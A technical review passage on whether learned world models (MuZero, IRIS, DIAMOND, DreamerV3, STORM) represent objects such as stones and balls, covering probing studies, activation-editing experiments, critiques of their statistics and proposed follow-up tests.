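The Sokoban and maze agents have no built-in search, so researchers had to infer planning from their behaviour and activations. Leela's engine does run a tree search, but it searches real chess positions generated from the rules. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, searches through latent states that its own network computes. Its search can account for a stone or a ball only if those states contain some information about it. MuZero therefore allows the most direct test of whether planning uses an object variable, which is to see whether changing the object in the state where the search begins changes which moves the search favours. No published study appears to have done this, but several have examined what the latent states contain.

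### Three functions and a search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues built MuZero from three functions that are trained together (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019).

- The representation function h turns the observations so far into a first latent state, the root: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
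- The prediction function f gives a policy and a value for any latent state: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The search grows a tree from s⁰. Each simulation follows actions down the tree until it reaches one that it has not tried, calls g to create the new state and f to evaluate it, and passes the result back up to the root. At each state s it follows the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c·P(s, a)·√(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

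Q is the average value found so far, P is the probability from the policy, N counts visits, the sum runs over all actions b, and c is nearly constant. The agent chooses its real move according to the visit counts at the root. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Once h has produced the root, the search has no access to the board or screen, apart from a list of legal moves at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search can put a stone on an occupied point or play on after the game has ended.

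Without being given the rules, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. It also set a new record across 57 Atari games.

### Nothing in the loss asks for objects

To train the network, Schrittwieser and colleagues took a moment t from a recorded game, computed s⁰, and applied g to the next K = 5 actions that the agent had really taken. The loss is

L = Σ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²,

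where the sum runs from k = 0 to K. Here u is the reward the agent received and π is the distribution of visits in the search it ran at that step. In board games z is the final result, and in Atari games it is an estimate from later rewards. The last term, whose c is a separate constant, keeps the weights θ small. No term compares sᵏ with a board or a picture. No term even compares it with h(o₁, …, oₜ₊ₖ), the state that the network computes when the real step arrives.

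Suppose a monster sits in a sealed room where it can neither hurt the player nor earn the player points. Two screens that differ only in the monster's position lead to the same rewards whatever the player does, so the best predictions for them are the same. The function h can therefore give both screens the same latent state without increasing the loss. If it does, no probe can find the monster in that state and no edit to the state can move it. Training doesn't require the network to either keep or drop such objects.

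The latent state could also merge objects that do matter. In a game with a bat and a ball, it might hold only the distance between the bat and where the ball will come down. That distance could be enough to play well, but an experimenter could not set the ball's position separately from the bat's.

### Latent states small enough to draw

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained agents on control tasks simple enough to plot. One was MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. Two numbers, position and velocity, completely describe the car's state. The agent's latent state had four numbers, which the researchers projected onto three dimensions.

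Near the end of training, the grid of positions and velocities formed a curved sheet in the latent space, stretched in some places and compressed in others. States with similar values lay close together, but some states with nearly the same position and velocity lay far apart because the car needs many steps to get from one to the other. MuZero had therefore recovered much of the true state without being trained to do so. However, position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the goal, so the state contained nothing that the network could safely ignore.

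De Vries and colleagues then computed the latent states for one successful run in two ways. They passed each real observation through h, and they also encoded only the first observation and applied g from there. The two paths should describe the same car, but across experiments they repeatedly ran through different regions of the latent space. The agent can still play well, because f can learn the right values in both regions. But a probe fitted on states from h may be inaccurate on states from g, and a direction that moves an object at the root may have a different effect a few imagined steps later.

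The paper tests two remedies. A consistency loss penalises the squared distance between each state from g and the matching state from h, and a decoder loss trains an extra network to reconstruct the real observation from the latent state. Both sped up learning in MountainCar but did not improve the final result. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, neither helped. Plain MuZero solved that task about 75% of the time, while an agent with a perfect model always solved it.

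In a "blindfold" test on MountainCar, the agent received real observations only at set intervals and relied on g in between. All versions coped with gaps of up to ten steps. One version with the consistency loss still solved the task with gaps of 200 steps, although this result comes from a single run.

### Values for moves the agent would not make

If g simulated the objects in a game, it should predict the results of unusual actions about as well as those of usual ones. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this on 30 agents each for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 for the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions (h is a number of steps here), they measured the error

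|Σ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ − Σ γᵏuᵏ|,

where r is the real reward, u is the reward that the model predicts, and γ gives later rewards slightly less weight.

For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps, even within the five or ten steps used in training. He and colleagues then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning because a search can't find a good policy if the model doesn't predict that it is good.

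To see what the model contributes to the search, the researchers replaced the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. They also gave every action the same prior probability, so the policy no longer guided the search. This "free search" worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much worse than the same search in the real game. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the policy guided the search again, the search did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

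Besides saving time, the policy therefore keeps the search among actions for which the model is fairly accurate. He and colleagues confirmed this in Cart Pole by measuring errors along the paths that the search explored. They suspect that MuZero succeeds partly because the model helps the network represent policies and values, rather than because it is a good simulator. Their measure covers only rewards, so an error could mean either that g lost track of an object or that g tracked it correctly but predicted the wrong reward.

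### Decoding imagined boards and screens

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, looked at objects directly. They trained one agent for each of five games, together with a decoder d that turns a latent state back into an observation. The total loss was

L + λ_d Σ ℓᵈ(oₜ₊ₖ, d(sᵏ)) + λ_c Σ ℓᶜ(h(oₜ₊ₖ), sᵏ).

The middle term penalises errors in the decoded pictures. The last term, used only for the Atari games, is a consistency loss. λ_d was 1 for board games and 25 for Atari. The researchers compared decoded pictures with real ones after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 imagined steps. The comparison in the last column of the table is with 400 simulations per move.

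| Game | Decoded from the real observation | After more imagined steps | Play with thousands of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 | Stones accurate | Clear at first, blurred by step 20 | Stronger |
| Gomoku, 15×15 | Mostly accurate, some false stones | Clear at first, blurred by step 20 | Stronger |
| Breakout | Ball missing | Paddle and bricks blur | Weaker |
| Ms. Pacman | Moving objects unclear | Pacman and ghosts blur | Weaker |
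| Pong | Ball blurred | Ball blurs further | Unchanged |

Guei and colleagues also plotted the sequence of decoded pictures over whole games. In the board games, the decoded sequence stayed close to the real one even when g ran from the first move with no further input from the board. In the Atari games, it stayed close only when g had started from a real screen five steps earlier, the furthest ahead g was run in training. Positions from early in training, which the finished agent rarely reaches, also decoded worse.

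They attribute the difference between board and Atari games to visual complexity. Another likely reason is that in a board game, each player's action specifies where the next stone goes. In Gomoku, for example, g only has to add that stone. In an Atari game, a ghost moves on its own, so g has to predict where it will go.

In a decoded Gomoku search tree, legal positions were clear, but states became blurred after a stone landed on an occupied point or play continued past the end of the game. The value estimates were more robust than the decoded states. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, values stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps past the end.

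### How the search tolerates errors

The search averages many value estimates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, leaving only the average error. In Go, Guei and colleagues found much smaller errors when they averaged over 15 or 30 imagined steps instead of using one. They argue that search still converges on the best move if the average error shrinks to zero. Their experiments make this condition plausible for Go, but nothing guarantees it. In Pong, averaging made no difference. The errors there stayed within a narrow range and were apparently always in the same direction, which is harmless if the bias is about equal for all actions.

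MuZero played worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman when its search used thousands of simulations, because larger search trees reach deeper predicted states, which are less accurate.

Good play is therefore weak evidence that the imagined states are right. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) makes a similar point about a different kind of planner, which scores action sequences by how close their predicted outcome is to a goal image. In the Push-T task, a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with a small search and 67.4% with a wider one, using the same scoring.

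### Objects that the decoder may have put there

Guei and colleagues trained the decoder jointly with the agent, so the decoder's loss also updated the representation network h and the dynamics network g. This made the latent states more likely to contain stones and balls. A clear stone in a decoded board therefore shows that this agent's state contains the stone, but not that the state of a MuZero agent trained without a decoder would.

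In a comparison on Breakout, the decoded screens were mostly wrong when the weight λ_d was 15 or below and much better when it was 25 or above. The agents' scores showed no clear trend. The extra weight may have forced more of the screen into the latent state, or it may just have trained the decoder faster.

A fairer test lets the decoder learn from the latent states without changing them. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) blocked the decoder's training signal before it reached the rest of the network, which makes the decoder a kind of probe. The paper compared plain MuZero with a jointly trained version on two games with randomly generated levels, Chaser and Climber. In Chaser, plain MuZero's latent state held the character's precise position at the current step but not five imagined steps later, when the jointly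 trained version could still predict it.

This is the best available evidence about plain MuZero, and it suggests that an object can be present at the root and fade during the search. But it rests on a visual comparison of example frames. The plain agent's decoder also minimised only the average pixel error, which a small missing object barely affects, while the joint version also penalised the worst pixel. So an object missing from a decoded picture may still be in the latent state.

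Joint training can also change how well the agent plays. On new levels across 16 games, Anand and colleagues found that plain MuZero averaged a normalised score of 0.50, compared with 0.57 with the decoder loss. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, had found that such a loss made the model slightly more accurate but didn't change MuZero's behaviour much. Popovici (2025), in *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, trained agents on only about 100,000 steps of play. The consistency loss raised average scores in Pong and Breakout, the decoder loss improved scores in no game, and both lowered scores in Ms. Pacman. The exact effects are uncertain because there were only five to ten runs per setting and results differed widely between runs.

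### The missing experiment

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes that a usable world model should support questions about what would happen if an object moved. Decoding MuZero's states can't answer such a question, because it shows what a state contains but not how the search uses it. The closest existing interventions are Bush and colleagues' edits to their Sokoban agent's planned routes. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) runs a MuZero-style search over object slots and learns a relevance score for each object, but does not treat these scores as identified causal effects.

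Gomoku would suit the experiment because Guei and colleagues' version of the game gives the network only the current stones and whose turn it is. In Go, the input includes earlier boards, so an experimenter would also have to invent a history for the altered position.

1. Train a plain MuZero agent, freeze it, and fit probes for the contents of each point on its root states.
2. Choose a position A and make a position B by moving one black stone to a distant empty point. (Removing the stone would leave a number of stones that cannot occur in normal play.)
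3. Compute the root state of A and add the probe directions that empty the old point and put a black stone on the new one. De Vries and colleagues' version of MuZero rescales every latent state to run from 0 to 1, and in such a network the edited state needs the same rescaling.
4. Run the search from A's root, the edited root and B's root, with the same number of simulations and B's list of legal moves each time.
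5. Turn the visit counts into shares π, and measure the distance between two searches as D(π, π′) = ½ Σ |π(a) − π′(a)|.

The score for the edit is then

1 − D(π_edit, π_B) / D(π_A, π_B).

The score is 1 if the edited search matches the search from the truly altered position, and 0 if the edit does no better than the unedited baseline. Moving the stone has to change the search, or the denominator will be close to zero. For example, Black might have four stones in a row with one open end, so that White must block at once. If one of the four is moved to a far corner, Black needs two more stones to win, and White's search should spend far fewer visits on the blocking point.

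Random directions of equal length would again serve as a control. Replacing the whole root state with B's would be uninformative, because the search depends only on the root state and would necessarily give B's visit counts. For the same reason, the network can't restore the old stone from the game record, the way Othello-GPT restores a flipped disc, until h encodes the next real observation. The stone could still reappear or fade as g computes imagined states. Checking this would require separate probes for those states, because they diverge from the states h produces.

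A high score would not show that the search had used the stone. The function f computes a policy directly from the edited root, and that policy steers the visits, so it could account for the score. This explanation is plausible because Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero plays Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy. To test it, the experimenter could keep the root's P at its values for position A and run the edited search again. Any remaining shift in visits would have to come from the values of imagined states. To test whether good planning depends on the stone, the experimenter could also erase the stone's direction from the imagined states and check whether the search chooses worse moves.

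Guei and colleagues offer their trained agents for download, so a first version of the experiment would not require training a new agent. Its results might not hold for a plain MuZero agent, because the downloadable agents also learned to reconstruct their boards.

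## Atari simulators: reading and shifting the ball and paddle

MuZero's training never compares its latent states with the screen, so those states can leave out the ball. Other agents learn inside simulators, which are world models that predict the next screen. If a simulator fails to track the ball, the screens it generates will be visibly wrong. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) looked for the positions of the ball and paddle inside two of these simulators, then shifted the activations along the directions found. The positions can be read from the activations, but the results of shifting them support a weaker conclusion than the paper draws.

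### Labels from the console's memory

To train a probe, a researcher has to know the ball's true position in thousands of frames. The Atari 2600 console stored such values in 128 bytes of memory, which the standard emulator lets other programs read. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used annotated versions of the games' code to identify which byte holds each variable. Their benchmark has 308 labels across 22 games, including six for Pong: the ball's two coordinates, the vertical positions of the two paddles and the two scores.

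*OCAtari* (2023) points out that games add offsets when they draw objects, so a position stored in memory may not match the object's position on the screen. It also notes that the 2019 labels are incomplete for some games. A fixed offset doesn't affect a linear probe, because the probe's constant term absorbs it, but anyone checking where an edited ball appears in a generated picture has to account for it.

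Anand and colleagues compared several ways of training a network, without labels, to summarise a screen in 256 numbers. Linear probes read scores, clocks and other displays much better than balls and missiles. For a network trained to predict the next screen's pixels, the average F1 was 0.76 for displays and 0.31 for small objects. Their own method, which trains a network to match patches of consecutive screens, reached 0.51 on small objects, and a network trained directly on the labels reached 0.66. Anand and colleagues think pixel prediction does badly on small objects because a ball covers so few pixels that getting it wrong hardly increases the training loss.

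### Two ways to generate a screen

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced the first simulator, IRIS. In the version Zhang studied, an encoder converts each 64×64 screen into a 4×4 grid of tokens from a vocabulary of 512. The whole screen, including the bricks, paddle, ball and score, is therefore represented in 16 × 9 = 144 bits. A transformer with ten layers reads the tokens of past screens and the player's actions, and predicts the next screen's tokens one at a time. A decoder turns the predicted tokens back into a picture. The agent practises only in these generated games and plays the real game to collect more training data.

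Micheli and colleagues show a Pong sequence in which IRIS, given two real frames and the real actions, correctly predicted the ball's path, both paddles and the score change. They also found that games with small but important details needed more tokens per screen.

DIAMOND, which Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, works on the picture itself. During training, the researchers add noise to the real next screen x and train a network D to remove it, given the recent screens and actions. The loss is

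‖D(x + noise, past screens, past actions) − x‖².

DIAMOND generates a screen by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in three steps. Its network shrinks the picture to a small array, the bottleneck, then expands it, while skip connections carry fine detail around the bottleneck. In a comparison on Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, IRIS's bricks and score changed between frames for no reason. DIAMOND's bricks and score stayed consistent, and the score rose by the correct seven points when the ball broke a red brick.

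### What the probes could read

Zhang took activations for 10,000 frames per game and fitted linear probes at every layer, along with small nonlinear ones. The score is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the true value),

so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that always guesses the average scores 0. These are the best layers for Breakout.

| Probe | Ball, across | Ball, down | Paddle | Score |
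|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

The paddle and score columns provide almost no evidence about the simulators, since a linear probe on the raw picture does about as well. The ball results are more informative, but their baseline is poor. Its R² of −1.31 is far worse than guessing the average, which means that the probe fitted noise in its training frames. Overfitting was likely because a 64×64 colour picture has 12,288 numbers and each probe trained on only 8,000 frames. A probe with a stronger penalty on large weights might have found the ball in the pixels.

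The untrained model's baseline also looks too low. It scored −1.14 even for the paddle, whereas Anand and colleagues could read a good deal of information from an untrained network (an average F1 of 0.44, compared with 0.14 for always guessing the most common answer).

Most of the information IRIS has about the ball is already present in its image encoder, before the transformer runs. Probes predict the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83 from the encoder and at most 0.85 from the transformer. Zhang suggests that the encoder locates objects and the transformer handles movement, but probes for current position can't test the claim about movement.

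In DIAMOND, a linear probe predicts the ball's position most accurately at the bottleneck. At one later layer, the linear probe's R² is −0.27 and a nonlinear probe's is 0.91, so that layer encodes the position nonlinearly. Editing along a single direction would therefore be a poor choice there.

### Why the ball is harder than the paddle

An R² of 0.85 still leaves a typical error of √0.15, or 39%, of the ball's standard deviation. If the ball spent equal time at every point across the screen, this would be about 11% of the screen's width. The same calculation gives 0.7% for the paddle in IRIS.

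The ball is harder to read than the paddle partly because, as Anand and colleagues noted, a few wrong pixels add little to the training loss. Compression makes this worse in IRIS, since each token covers roughly a 16×16 block of pixels and a ball that moves within one block may not change the token. The probe also sees fewer examples of each ball position, because the ball can be almost anywhere on the screen, while the paddle slides along one line and appears many times in every position over 10,000 frames. Speed probably matters too. If the picture and the memory reading are slightly out of step, the label will be further off for the ball than for the slower paddle.

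The ball was much easier to read in Pong, which has no bricks, with a linear R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. This suggests that clutter causes much of the difficulty in Breakout, though it doesn't explain why the ball's vertical position is so much harder to read there than its horizontal position.

### Pushing along the probe's direction

To test causation, Zhang edited the fifth layer of IRIS's transformer on Breakout by adding the probe's direction ŵ, scaled to length one and multiplied by a strength α. Zhang then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The correlation between the size of α and the divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. According to Zhang, this confirms that the simulator uses these representations.

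But a high correlation is what we should expect from almost any direction. For small edits, the divergence is approximately

½α² ŵᵀFŵ,

where the matrix F records how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each activation. Unless the direction has no effect at all, the divergence therefore grows with α². The correlation between α and α², for strengths spread evenly upwards from zero, is √15/4, or 0.97. A direction that had nothing to do with the ball would give the same number. Zhang reports no random directions for comparison, and they would have been more informative in the size of the effect than in the correlation.

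The small size of the effect is also a problem. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and only 0.002 for the ball. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.002 means that no token's probability changed by more than about three percentage points on average. If the edit had moved the ball to another part of the screen, the model should have predicted different tokens there. The edit may have been too weak or made at the wrong layer, or the direction may barely affect the prediction.

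Zhang takes the sixteenfold difference in divergence between paddle and ball as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. But divergence grows with the square of the push, so this corresponds to only a fourfold difference in sensitivity. Equal values of α also need not correspond to equal movements on the screen, because the same step along two probe directions can change one probe's reading by ten pixels and the other's by two.

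A separate experiment replaced each of the 16 tokens in turn. Replacing the token that covered part of the score and bricks had the largest effect, with a divergence above 1.0. The effect of replacing a token correlated moderately with its distance from the ball in Breakout (about 0.56), but hardly at all in Pong (0.13). The experiment shows which regions of the screen the prediction depends on, but not which variables.

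### Checking where the ball goes

The missing measurement is the position of the ball in the generated picture. Suppose the probe reads the ball's position as w·h + b.

1. Choose a displacement Δ, say eight pixels to the right, and add Δw/‖w‖² to the activations h. This raises the probe's reading by exactly Δ.
2. Generate the next screen with and without the edit, using the same action and the same random numbers.
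3. Find the ball in both pictures and measure how far apart the two positions are.
4. Repeat with many displacements in both directions, and fit a line to the achieved displacement against the requested one.

A slope of 1 would mean that the ball moves to where the experimenter intended, and a slope of 0 that it doesn't move. The paddle and bricks should not move, and edits of equal length in random directions should give a slope near 0. If the edit moves a falling ball just past the end of the paddle, the simulator should also then predict a miss, as the game's rules require. A KL divergence can't distinguish any of these outcomes from the ball vanishing.

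Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a test of this kind on a much simpler simulator, which receives the coordinates of two colliding discs as numbers rather than an image and keeps a hidden state of 192 numbers. To change one disc's velocity, they first gave the simulator the changed velocity as input, recorded how the hidden state differed, and found the four directions that best summarised these differences. They then used a linear formula to calculate how far to shift the hidden state along each direction, based on the current positions and velocities and the requested change.

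After a single edit, the simulator ran for 12 steps, and its trajectory was compared with the true physics. The method passed on two of three newly trained networks and narrowly failed one of two conditions on the third. Random edits of the same size failed on all three.

Editing a disc's position did not pass the test. The intended edits met the basic accuracy criterion in all three networks tested, but so did random edits and no edit at all. Presumably the displacements were so small that the original trajectory already met the criterion. Without these controls, the position edits would have looked successful. Zhang's experiment also tried to shift positions, but had neither these controls nor a target trajectory.

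### Balls that vanish without an edit

A simulator can handle an edited ball properly only if it handles ordinary balls properly. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained five agents, including DIAMOND, and froze their simulators. A separate policy, trained in real Pong, then chose the actions while each simulator generated the screens. All five simulators made obvious mistakes. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's simulator, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. TWISTER's produced an impossible bounce, Simulus's reversed the ball in mid-flight, and STORM's failed to respond properly to the player's actions.

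These are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often each failure happens. The pictures looked consistent when each agent's own policy chose the actions. A simulator can therefore be fairly accurate in the situations its agent gets into and unreliable elsewhere. MuZero's model is similarly unreliable when it evaluates actions the agent would rarely choose. IRIS was not among the five, but its flawless Pong sequence is also a single example.

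Lu and colleagues also trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen simulator and had it play real Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21. The first two columns of results below compare the new policy with the original agent.

| Simulator | Original agent | New policy in frozen simulator | Retrained, ordinary loss | Retrained, extra ball loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
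| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The drop also occurs in games other than Pong. The new policies did worse than the original agents in 22 to 26 of the 26 Atari games tested, depending on the simulator. This comparison excludes DIAMOND, which required too much compute. Each result comes from one training run.

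The gap could have causes besides lost balls. The original agents kept updating their simulators with real play, which could correct errors before a policy learned to exploit them. When Lu and colleagues froze the simulators at earlier stages and let the policies keep learning, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse but Simulus did not, so the lack of these updates explains only part of the gap.

The last two columns test a remedy called concept-guided spatial regularization. An image-segmentation model marks the ball's pixels in the training screens, and the simulator's loss gains the term

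Σ mₚ(xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σ mₚ),

where xₚ and x̂ₚ are the real and predicted values of pixel p, and mₚ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. If the ball covers 4 of 4,096 pixels, it accounts for a thousandth of an ordinary average over the picture. Here it accounts for everything.

For these columns, the researchers retrained all the simulators on the same recorded games and paired each with the same standard policy, which learned from the generated images. The extra term raised the average result by 5.8 to 12.0 points in four simulators. The researchers chose the term's weight from three candidates using the same Pong results, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favour. TWISTER's results also varied widely between runs. The generated sequences improved visibly in DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. STORM didn't benefit, probably because its main fault is how it responds to actions.

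This supports the idea that ordinary training neglects small objects. Lu and colleagues judged only the pictures and the play, so their results don't show whether the ball also became easier to read or set inside the network. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which object matters.

### The same action in the game and in the simulator

A simulator may represent the current situation well and still incorrectly predict what an action will change. Vakalis (2026) measured this directly in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, using simulated robots instead of Atari games. The interventions changed the actions, not the activations. In the Cheetah task, where the robot runs, the variable was its speed after five steps.

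The procedure has three stages. First, a probe must read the current speed from the simulator's encoding of real observations. Second, when the actions are changed in the real environment, a probe must detect the effect in the encoding of the real outcome. Third, if both checks succeed, Vakalis runs the simulator forward with the original and the changed actions and compares the imagined effect with the real one. Without the first two stages, a bad score could mean that the probe was bad.

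Three versions of a simulator called LeWorldModel passed both preliminary stages on Cheetah, with an R² of about 0.6 for the current speed. For the imagined effects, R² was between −6.33 and −3.36, much worse than predicting that the action made no difference. The overall change in the activations was close to the real one (cosine 0.85 to 0.89), so a general comparison of activations would have missed this failure. But the part that the probe reads as speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

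The results were less extreme elsewhere. Five versions of another simulator, PreJEPA, mostly underestimated the effects and scored close to zero. On a second task, Finger Spin, one LeWorldModel network scored −0.87 and two others scored 0.29 and 0.37. In every case, the same probe made larger errors on the imagined outcome than on the real one. The Finger Spin results are better evidence of this gap, because the probe explained 73% to 79% of the variance in LeWorldModel's real effects there, compared with only 13% to 20% on Cheetah.

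Vakalis also found that whether a probe works can depend on which activations it reads. DreamerV3 computes probabilities for a set of categories and then draws a sample from them. Probes met the study's standard for reading the task variable's current value when they used the scores behind those probabilities, but not when they used the sample or the network's other memory.

Pong would be a good game for repeating the procedure. Starting from the same frame, an experimenter could press "up" in one run and nothing in another, in both the real game and the simulator, and compare the resulting paddle heights. The true heights can be read from the console's memory. The ball would serve as a control, because pressing "up" should not change its path until it reaches the paddle.

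## DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM: how long an edit lasts

A simulator builds each prediction on its earlier ones, so an edit has to last through later predictions as well as the current one, after the experimenter has stopped editing. If an edit moves the ball in one generated screen and the ball jumps back in the next, the edit is almost useless to a planner that looks ten steps ahead. An edit to Othello-GPT only has to last through the remaining layers of a single pass, and even there later layers tend to restore the old value.

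*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well edits persist in the simulators DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM. All the edits were corrections, meant to bring a faulty prediction closer to the real scene. The results therefore show how long a correction lasts, but not whether an experimenter could put an object wherever they liked.

### What each simulator remembers

DIAMOND, the diffusion simulator, remembers only the last four screens. The other two keep an internal memory.

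DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced, describes each moment in two parts. The recurrent state h is a vector that the network updates at every step from its previous value, the previous sample z and the previous action a:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

The sample zₜ is a set of categories that the network draws at random from predicted probabilities. The network computes these probabilities from hₜ and the real screen when one is available, and from hₜ alone when the simulator runs on its own. A decoder then turns hₜ and zₜ into a picture.

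*STORM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the recurrent update with a transformer. The transformer takes the samples and actions so far and predicts the probabilities for the next sample, which has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. It caches intermediate results from earlier steps to avoid recomputing them, and this cache serves as its memory. STORM's decoder produces the picture from the sample zₜ alone, whereas DreamerV3's also uses the recurrent state.

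### One edit, then eight predictions

The study uses three tasks: Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles; Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole; and CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The test set has 229 events (41 from Crafter, 96 from Cartpole and 92 from CoinRun) from 133 separate episodes or levels. For each event, Yao and colleagues did the following.

1. They gave the simulator real screens: four for DIAMOND, 64 for DreamerV3 and eight for STORM.
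2. They let it predict four screens on its own, which gives errors time to build up.
3. They edited its activations once, while it produced the next screen (step 0).
4. They let it predict eight more screens with no further edits and no real screens.

A second, unedited run used the same actions and random numbers, so any difference between the two runs comes from the edit. In DIAMOND, the edit changes a late layer of the network each time the network removes noise from the picture. In DreamerV3 and STORM, it changes the scores that determine the probabilities for z and does not edit the memory.

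The quality q of a predicted screen runs from 0 to 100. It measures how many tiles are right in Crafter, how well the predicted cart and pole overlap with the real ones in Cartpole, and how much of the terrain is right in CoinRun. If q₀ is the quality of the untouched run, then

immediate gain = E[q(0) − q₀(0)],

sustained gain = E[Σ v(h)(q(h) − q₀(h)) / Σ v(h)],

where the sums run over steps h = 1 to 8, and v(h) is 1 if the real screen at that step can be scored and 0 otherwise. E is an average that gives every episode or level equal weight. Because the three quality scales differ, gains are comparable only within a task.

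Breakout was originally a candidate too, with the ball as the object to measure. Yao and colleagues replaced it with CoinRun because a ball detector found the ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's predicted screens, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. Their STORM network for Breakout came from an interrupted training run, but Zhang and colleagues had already reported that STORM struggles with a single small moving object. The study therefore doesn't cover this kind of object, which would be the most interesting to edit.

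### Copying in the right activity

The *reference edit*, a form of activation patching, replaces the simulator's activations with those the simulator computes from real screens. In DreamerV3 and STORM, those screens include the one at the moment of the edit, while DIAMOND uses the four just before it. The reference edit shows how much a correction at that point in the network can achieve, but it does not isolate an object, because it replaces activity that describes the whole screen.

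In one CoinRun level, the reference edit raised STORM's terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, which was lower than before the edit but higher than the untouched run's 61.3%. The gain had shrunk from about 24 points to about 9. Yao and colleagues chose this event because it shows a clear repair that fades. STORM's average gain on CoinRun was 6.17 points at the edit and 2.65 at step 8.

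The table gives the reference edit's average gains, in points. The last column shows the best sustained gain among ten other editors, which had to work out the correction themselves.

| Simulator and task | Reference, at the edit | Reference, sustained | Reference, step 8 | Best fitted editor, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 8.02 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 12.71 | 0.32 |
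| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 1.47 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 8.09 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 2.65 | 0.44 |

The reference edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations. In five of them, the average gain shrank as Yao and colleagues extended the window from one step to eight. One likely reason in Crafter and CoinRun is that new parts of the world come into view as the player moves, and a correction to the current screen can't specify them. In DIAMOND's Cartpole, the gain more than doubled by step 8. It may have grown only because the unedited run got worse, since a small error in the pole's angle can lead to a larger one later.

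The gains were smallest in DreamerV3, possibly because it made fewer errors to begin with. In a preliminary check on CoinRun, its terrain accuracy without edits was 94.2%, compared with 90.7% for STORM and 82.1% for DIAMOND. The edit also leaves DreamerV3's recurrent state unchanged, and that state still affects the picture.

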